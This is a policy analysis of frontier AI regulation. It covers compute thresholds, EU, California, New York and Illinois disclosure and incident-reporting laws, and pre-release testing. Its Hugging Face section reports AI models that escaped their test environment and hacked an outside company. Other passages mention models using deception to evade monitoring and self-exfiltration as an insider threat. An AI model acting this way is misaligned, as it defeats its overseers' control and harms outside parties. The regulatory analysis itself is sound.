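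A developer can challenge that presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the heavier duties end. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, so a very capable model would not automatically be in the category.

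The definition changes as the best models improve, but the compute threshold has stayed the same. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which is about tenfold every year and a half. A threshold that identified the leading models in 2023 therefore soon covers many ordinary ones. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, and that it hadn't committed to doing so. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵.

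Forecasts of how many models will cross the line vary so widely that a regulator can hardly use them to plan its staffing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number above 10²⁵, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold should help the law cover smaller models that pose serious risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using it on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that it could help with some stages of making a biological weapon. The Commission would consider the criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, including the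 model's size, its data and the kinds of input and output it handles.

The obvious weakness in the argument is that the category covers only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, such a model can generate language, or make images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The rule isn't absolute, but a law about specialized biology tools would deal with ESM3 more directly than interpreting "general" broadly enough to include it.

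### Is training compute still a good test?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the standard defence of compute as the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. Calculating it early is a large advantage, since nobody can count a model's users or measure its hacking skill before the model exists.

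Outside verification is possible but not yet common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main compute rules have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarizes her as arguing that the relationship between compute and risk isn't stable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A threshold also ignores how people use a model after training. Hooker and defenders of thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and disagree mostly about how quickly it is getting worse.

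Compute thresholds are likely to get worse at identifying dangerous models, partly because better data and algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous skill halves every year. A skill that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a fixed American threshold would no longer cover new models that have it.

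A model can also become more capable by using more computing power after training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month, almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though the bill was aimed at the next generation of frontier models.

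A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model uses to answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as many, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts.

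Adding this later computing time to the total would make it largely a measure of how popular a model is, because one of that size would use 10²⁵ operations in producing about 12 trillion tokens for its customers. Ansari examines ways to govern models while they run and finds that 15 of 20 possible techniques build on technology already in commercial use. None of them was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

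A model can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. A law could also count the operations used to train the teacher, but a company that used a competitor's model as the teacher would probably not know that number.

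Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 supports a modest role for compute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone, and that it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, say other measures still do worse before a model's release, but they warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened.

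This is a good defence of using compute as a filter, but most American frontier law uses it to decide coverage outright. In the EU, a developer can contest its model's placement in the heavier tier, and the Commission can add smaller models to that tier. California has neither procedure, so its law covers a developer that trains a harmless model with more than 10²⁶ operations but not one whose dangerous model used 9 × 10²⁵.

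Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because the present one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Whether that is right depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to show governments what is coming next, the threshold should rise as the leading models advance. The same threshold can't also cover every model that can help with a particular kind of attack for long, because that purpose requires lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

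A threshold can make sense even if it covers nobody at first. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations as of February 2025. California enacted its law with that threshold seven months later, so the law was in place for models still to come.

### Spending, revenue, capability and users

One weakness of a compute threshold is that as chips become cheaper, smaller companies and eventually universities will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors of SB 1047 therefore added a second condition, that the compute had cost at least $100 million. But a dollar threshold still exempts anyone who trains a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below it. Companies could also dispute what the compute cost, since one that owns its chips pays a different amount from one that rents them.

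Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But it is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its models are. California's test would treat a company with $600 million in office software sales the same as one that earned $600 million from AI, if both had trained a frontier model.

Measured capability is much closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, and using it would catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a method that combines a model's scores on many tests into a simpler overall measure, which regulators could use to identify the most advanced models. This would suit the EU, whose legal definition already compares models with one another. But a high overall score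 doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and regulators could get the score only after the model was trained.

A more serious problem, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if a law applied only once they found one. It makes more sense to use capability to add duties for companies the law already covers, because another rule can then require them to test their models.

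A law could also use a model's number of users as a trigger, as another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A fault in a model that 300 million people use can do damage even if the model has no unusual abilities. The Commission already considers reach when it designates a model. Reach suits risks such as mass manipulation or a widespread outage, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a biological weapon, where a single user may be enough.

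### Covering the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to any company that spends enough on developing advanced AI, instead of to particular models. It would cover how the company behaves as well as what its models can do. Their sample text sets the threshold at $1 billion in spending in the previous or current calendar year, but only as an illustration. They don't say how strict the law should be, and its duties could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

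Some of the risks they describe have no obvious connection to one model's training. A developer might let a foreign government steal the method behind its next model, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Dozens of small models, none of which crosses a threshold, might together do what one large model could. A company might also own one model that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has some. Someone who combined them could create a risk that neither posed alone.

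A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, whatever it called the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect lawmakers would have to update such a rule less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models.

A company could try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by counting affiliates, and banking and labour law already have tests for treating linked firms as one. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt would also be easy to spot. Foreign developers may be harder to cover, since an American regulator can't easily check what a Chinese company spends.

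Leaving small companies out of a law creates a bigger gap if dangerous capabilities spread widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because new kinds of risk will probably appear at those companies first.

Bommasani and colleagues took a less favourable view a few weeks earlier, calling generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". The two positions are closer than they seem if the objection is mainly to thresholds being generic. Spending on advanced AI is a much better guide to a company's AI work than total revenue. By that reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's spending test is better than California's revenue test, although the bill weakens it by requiring companies to meet a revenue test too.

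The American laws already combine the two approaches. Kodama and Chen note that California covers a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model at the compute threshold. Some of the resulting duties concern the company's security and internal procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. It still uses compute to decide which companies are covered, so it would miss a company that worked only with many small models.

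### Internal models and fine-tuned copies

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's report on the incident found that a model it used only for internal research played the broadest confirmed role. A law that covered models only after public release would not have applied to that model.

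The American laws cover a developer from the start of training, so they apply even if the company keeps its model private. The EU's position is less clear, because its duties depend on a company "placing on the market" a general-purpose model. The Commission interprets this to include a model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, says some uncertainty remains about internal use.

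A company might use a private model to write most of the code for its public chatbot. It could call this work research, but the Commission could consider the model essential to the product. Andrš warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

When someone fine-tunes an open-weight model, it may be unclear who counts as the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, if the original figure is unknown and the model is in the systemic-risk category, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The threshold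 for modifying this model would therefore be about a quarter as high if Meta had kept its training compute secret.

Both limits are far above the computation needed to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the computation used in its original training, and could be enough to weaken its safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that when the Commission's AI Office drafted the guidelines in 2025, it assumed no existing modification was large enough to make the person responsible for it subject to the systemic-risk rules.

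The high limit protects thousands of harmless projects, such as a hospital adapting a model to its own records. A lower limit would burden them without stopping criminals, who would ignore the filing requirements. But the high limit also leaves the original developer as the only company with heavy duties, even though that developer can't control copies of its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, a small company that fine-tuned a model already above 10²⁶ might become a frontier developer, because the bill's summary counts the original training and any later "substantial modification" together. Much would depend on how officials defined "substantial", which the bill leaves to them.

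### A checklist for judging a definition

- **Whom does it catch today?** The drafters should be able to list the companies and models by name. A list full of two-year-old models will waste a regulator's time. If nobody can write the list because training figures are secret, the law needs a way to obtain them.
- **Whom should it catch, and does it miss them?** Useful test cases include a distilled model, a small model that reasons for hours, a model that never leaves the company, a fine-tuned open-weight model, and a rich startup with no revenue. Some may belong under a different law, but the drafters should have chosen to leave them out.
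- **Who can update it, and in which direction?** The European Commission can move its threshold up or down and add individual models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law to reach a dangerous model that took less compute.

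## Requiring published safety plans and incident reports

A disclosure law requires frontier developers to publish a plan for handling severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to officials. California, New York and Illinois all rely mainly on this kind of law, and the EU uses a stricter version.

### What a developer has to do

California's SB 53 is the template for the other two states. Before a large developer releases a new model, it must have a safety framework on its website that covers ten topics. The full list is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Among other things, the developer must explain how it decides whether a capability is dangerous, what it does about dangerous ones, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

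The developer then assesses the new model as its framework describes. No later than the day of release, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes the assessment, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The summary can go in the "system card" that most developers already publish with each major model. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

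Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they redacted and why. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Some information goes only to the state. About every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Any frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the office. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would have to report an incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

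Officials can't easily tell from outside whether a company is following its plan, so the law also protects employees who speak up. A developer may not silence or punish staff responsible for managing severe risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this channel as something Illinois added, but California already had it.)

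Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law protects every employee who reports a breach of the law. The special protection matters most when a company does something dangerous but legal. A safety tester who warned the state about a release of that kind would be protected, while an engineer in sales who gave the same warning might not be.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces most of its text. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed strong protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

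Before releasing the model or using it internally, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required yearly outside audits, made large computing providers identify customers who could be training such a model, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

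The bill set a standard of "reasonable care" for developers, which a court could apply regardless of what the company's own plan said. SB 53 mostly requires a company to do what it has promised.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He argued that any rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

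The objection about small models also applies to SB 53, even though Newsom signed it a year later. That law also relies on a compute threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But covering the wrong companies does less damage when the law mainly requires documents, because the developer of a harmless large model has to complete some paperwork rather than run a full safety programme.

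After the veto, Newsom convened the expert group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that a draft of the bill set no particular standards for the safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The law firm ZwillGen lists other parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including the safety procedures before training, the shutdown capability and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

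### New York and Illinois

New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version signed in December 2025 required developers to report stolen model weights and critical failures of their controls, according to the National Law Review. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the act's list of reportable incidents with California's narrower one.

The final act is stricter than California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), while California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" the topic. New York's wording makes it harder to comply with a page of general principles.

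New York's act has no whistleblower protection, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The omission may matter less because the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's faster deadline, and lets employees use the attorney general's existing hotline. It also adds a yearly outside audit. (CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the sponsor's announcement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, confirms that it is 72 hours.)

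### What counts as an incident

All three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
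- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, none of these laws would require the developer to report the theft unless somebody got hurt.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
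|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behaviour no user requested, stolen weights and critical failures of controls | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | The four events above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
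| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A major breach of cybersecurity, such as stolen weights | 5 days |
| | Someone's death | 10 days |
| | Serious damage to property, the environment, or people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

If a developer learned at 9 a.m. on June 1 that a model had deceived it and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on June 4 to tell New York and Illinois, and until June 16 to tell California. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal finding doesn't extend the deadline. The early report may be wrong or incomplete, but all three states let developers correct it later.

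### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice follows the same procedure but sets more minimum requirements. Its safety chapter requires companies to manage the risk of harmful manipulation as well as the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control. Kodama and Chen's guide shows how much more the Code requires than SB 53.

California requires a large developer to describe how it protects its model weights and to do what it describes. The Code also lets a company set its own security goal, but the goal must at least include protection against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a government. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.

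Under California's law, a company must say how it uses outside evaluators, but it could say that it uses none. Under the Code, independent evaluators should normally examine each new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release, enough computing power and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards.

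The Code also requires companies to follow up on their first incident report. They must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include the root cause and the company's corrective measures. The American laws require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies as an incident.

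The EU version relies less on public scrutiny. Companies give their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office, and publish summaries only where that would help manage the risks. A regulator therefore sees more than it would in California, but journalists and researchers may see less.

### The Hugging Face incident

The American approach faced its first real test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in even though SB 53 didn't require it to.

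*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason is fairly clear from the law's definition. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The damage was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

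Only the event involving deception is debatable. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, but the exception for tests applies only to those designed to provoke deception. The harder problem is that hacking out of a test environment doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Even if it did, someone would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The gap was therefore mainly in the list of incidents. The law already recognizes that a model can cause an incident before release, since its reporting form must include whether the incident involved internal use. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power, which leaves some doubt about whether a model still in training counts.

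SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the break-in. Its list included critical failures of a developer's controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and neither required an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. New York's original list also included critical failures of controls, but the state dropped it four months before the break-in.

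The EU Code might have required a report within five days, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in its own right. But it's unclear how far the EU's rules apply to a model that a company is still testing and hasn't put on the market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Constantin says OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

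OpenAI's proposed definition covered only conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its "confidential information". This fits the Hugging Face case well, but might not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any patient records. A better definition would also cover damage to outside systems and unauthorized use of them.

California had to rely on its general investigative powers. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued the company in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Officials could therefore demand information without a reporting rule, but only after they learned from OpenAI's announcement that there was something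 to investigate.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the law's requirements. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three for each.

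OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave the tiers. OpenAI assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

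This reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from a framework the law requires it to follow. If it assigned them privately, the law still required a public summary of the results. OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness Framework assessments were equivalent, which is plausible for hacking but difficult to argue for loss of control if the document has no such category.

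OpenAI has a better defence on manipulation than on loss of control, because California's law concerns only catastrophic risk and lists loss of control but not manipulation. The four categories in OpenAI's framework match those in the EU Code, so the company apparently wrote one document for both places. A court might decide that a promise about manipulation written for the EU isn't enforceable in California.

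The complaint also shows one way disclosure can work. The Midas Project had earlier graded companies on their Seoul commitments, which had no legal force. Under SB 53, a small nonprofit can compare a company's published plan with its published results and, if they don't match, point to a law the company may have broken.

### Does disclosure produce useful evidence?

Supporters see disclosure as a sensible first step when nobody knows which stricter rules would work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as building the evidence for future regulation without halting AI development. The extra work should be modest for the largest companies, since the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A disclosure rule is also easy to change if it turns out badly, which fits Collingridge's case for keeping decisions about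 technology reversible.

CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four may have tested without reporting it, but outsiders couldn't tell even whether they had. A duty to publish results would help outsiders find out.

The incident rules look less likely to produce good evidence. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public will see only anonymous yearly summaries. California's are due to start in January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. If California counts only events that meet the current definition, its first summary could be almost empty, even though models from several companies escaped their tests in 2026. Readers who don't know the definition might conclude that there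 were few incidents that year.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report, defends SB 53 as a critical first step, and accepts that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though both did the work before they moved.)

A broader definition could also produce too many reports. Models under test may try to get around restrictions thousands of times, and an agency that received a report on each attempt would struggle to find the important ones. One workable rule would require developers to report to the state only when a model reaches computers outside the company's own systems. Developers would keep their own records of failed attempts to leave the test environment.

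### Companies write their own standard

The more basic objection is that a company that writes its own standard can comply fully by promising very little. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

Making the promises binding may encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI got into trouble because its framework contained a specific commitment that outsiders could check. A cautious lawyer at another company might now recommend replacing "we will assign each model a tier" with "we consider a range of factors". New York's requirement for detail should help, but how much depends on how strictly its regulator interprets "detail".

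Companies can also lower a standard after publishing it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company deletes a promise of outside testing on March 1, releases a model without that testing on March 2, and publishes the change on March 31. The law appears to allow this. The state could argue that the old framework applied until the company published the new one, but that rule isn't in the text.

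Competition gives companies a reason to use this freedom. In April 2025, OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions for doing so, including publicly acknowledging the change. Still, if several companies adopted the same policy, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their standards.

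The same freedom lets companies improve their plans quickly. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face incident. If a legislature had written detailed testing rules in 2025, the tests it chose could easily have been out of date by 2026, and correcting the rules might have taken another year.

Legislators could keep most of this flexibility and still deal with the worst problems. They could set a minimum for what every plan must contain, as the EU Code does. They could also let companies strengthen their plans at any time, but require them to publish any weaker version before releasing a model under it.

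Even with those changes, disclosure rules would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A company could find that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon, publish an honest summary of that finding and release the model the same day. This would comply with SB 53 unless the company's own framework ruled it out. SB 1047 would have banned the release if it posed an unreasonable risk.

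## Requiring tests before release

A testing law would require someone to evaluate each new frontier model before the public can use it. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but no American law requires an outsider to examine the model itself.

### How a mandatory evaluation would work

Suppose legislators worry that a frontier model could help someone with little training shut down a hospital's computers. They have to describe that harm precisely enough to test for it. "Help" is too vague, because a search engine also helps. Legislators should specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert, what that person could already do without the model, and how much damage counts.

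The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", so a model that repeated a textbook wouldn't count. OpenAI was less careful in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although its proposals on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

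Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they need a substitute. A quiz about hacking is quick to write but reveals little about what a criminal could do with the model. A simulated hospital network reveals more but takes much longer to build. In biology, the most realistic test so far, Hong's laboratory trial, took eight weeks. A law should specify who chooses the tests, how often they must review them, and which questions they must keep secret. It shouldn't list the tests themselves, because developers would train their models to pass them and the list would soon be out of date.

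The tester then has to find the best the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails on one quick attempt may succeed with better tools and several hours to work. A law should therefore guarantee the tester enough time and computing power. It should also guarantee access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, to test what the model can do, and a version with them on, to test how hard they are to get past.

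The number of attempts also matters, because a model that can take over the simulated hospital a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. If a model fails a hundred times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3%. The law should also require a secure place to run these attempts, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

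Someone has to set the threshold for a dangerous result before testing begins, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to decide that a bad result is acceptable. In the hospital example, a model might fail if it took over the network in more than 5% of attempts with its safeguards off, and testers could also get past those safeguards within a week.

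The FRONTIER Act has no threshold of this kind. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. If an assessor put the chance at 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail, but no existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

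Finally, the law has to say who decides what happens after testing. A developer could strengthen the safeguards and try again, or release the model only to vetted users, so the choice doesn't have to be between release and a ban. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, wants people who defend critical infrastructure to get new models first, and would keep failed models off the market. OpenAI would let the government's testers recommend changes but leave the decision to the developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan notes that Anthropic proposed eight days later that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

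The law also needs a rule for when a changed model must be tested again. A model can improve greatly with only a small change in its version number, as happened between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who should do the testing

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training. But they also lose the most money if a test goes badly.

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five leading developers to examine models before release. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and also allow testing after release. The White House finalized a wider voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

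CAISI is in poor shape to take on a compulsory programme. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, although Sexton gives its budget as $15 million. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has been acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money. (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but most proposals use the old name.)

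CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, has about eight times its budget and more than 100 technical staff. But no British law requires developers to give AISI their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would be a private body with a government licence. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, while a statute that fixed one method would fall behind. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. Sexton thinks private verifiers might also be harder for the White House to pressure, though they would have more trouble getting classified information about weapons and foreign hackers.

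| Tester | Money and staff | Access to models | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own budget and researchers | Complete | It profits from the release |
| CAISI | $10–15 million a year; no permanent head | Voluntary agreements with five developers | The White House may influence its findings |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary | It needs to stay on good terms with developers |
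| IVO | Fees from developers | A legal right, if the FRONTIER Act passes | The developer chooses and pays it |

Khan thinks Congress should consider having the government do the testing. Licensing private assessors makes sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but only about five companies build frontier models. Government testers wouldn't depend on those companies for fees, and they would be closer to the classified data. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also argues that the government must provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet. The government could later hand some of the work to approved private firms while keeping the power to step in.

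A government tester would still need people from the AI companies, since few others know how to do the work. Khan recommends rules that keep them away from decisions about their former employers and make them wait before going back. A New York State Senate bill would let the state impose a similar waiting period on private verifiers' employees.

### Illinois's audit and the FRONTIER Act

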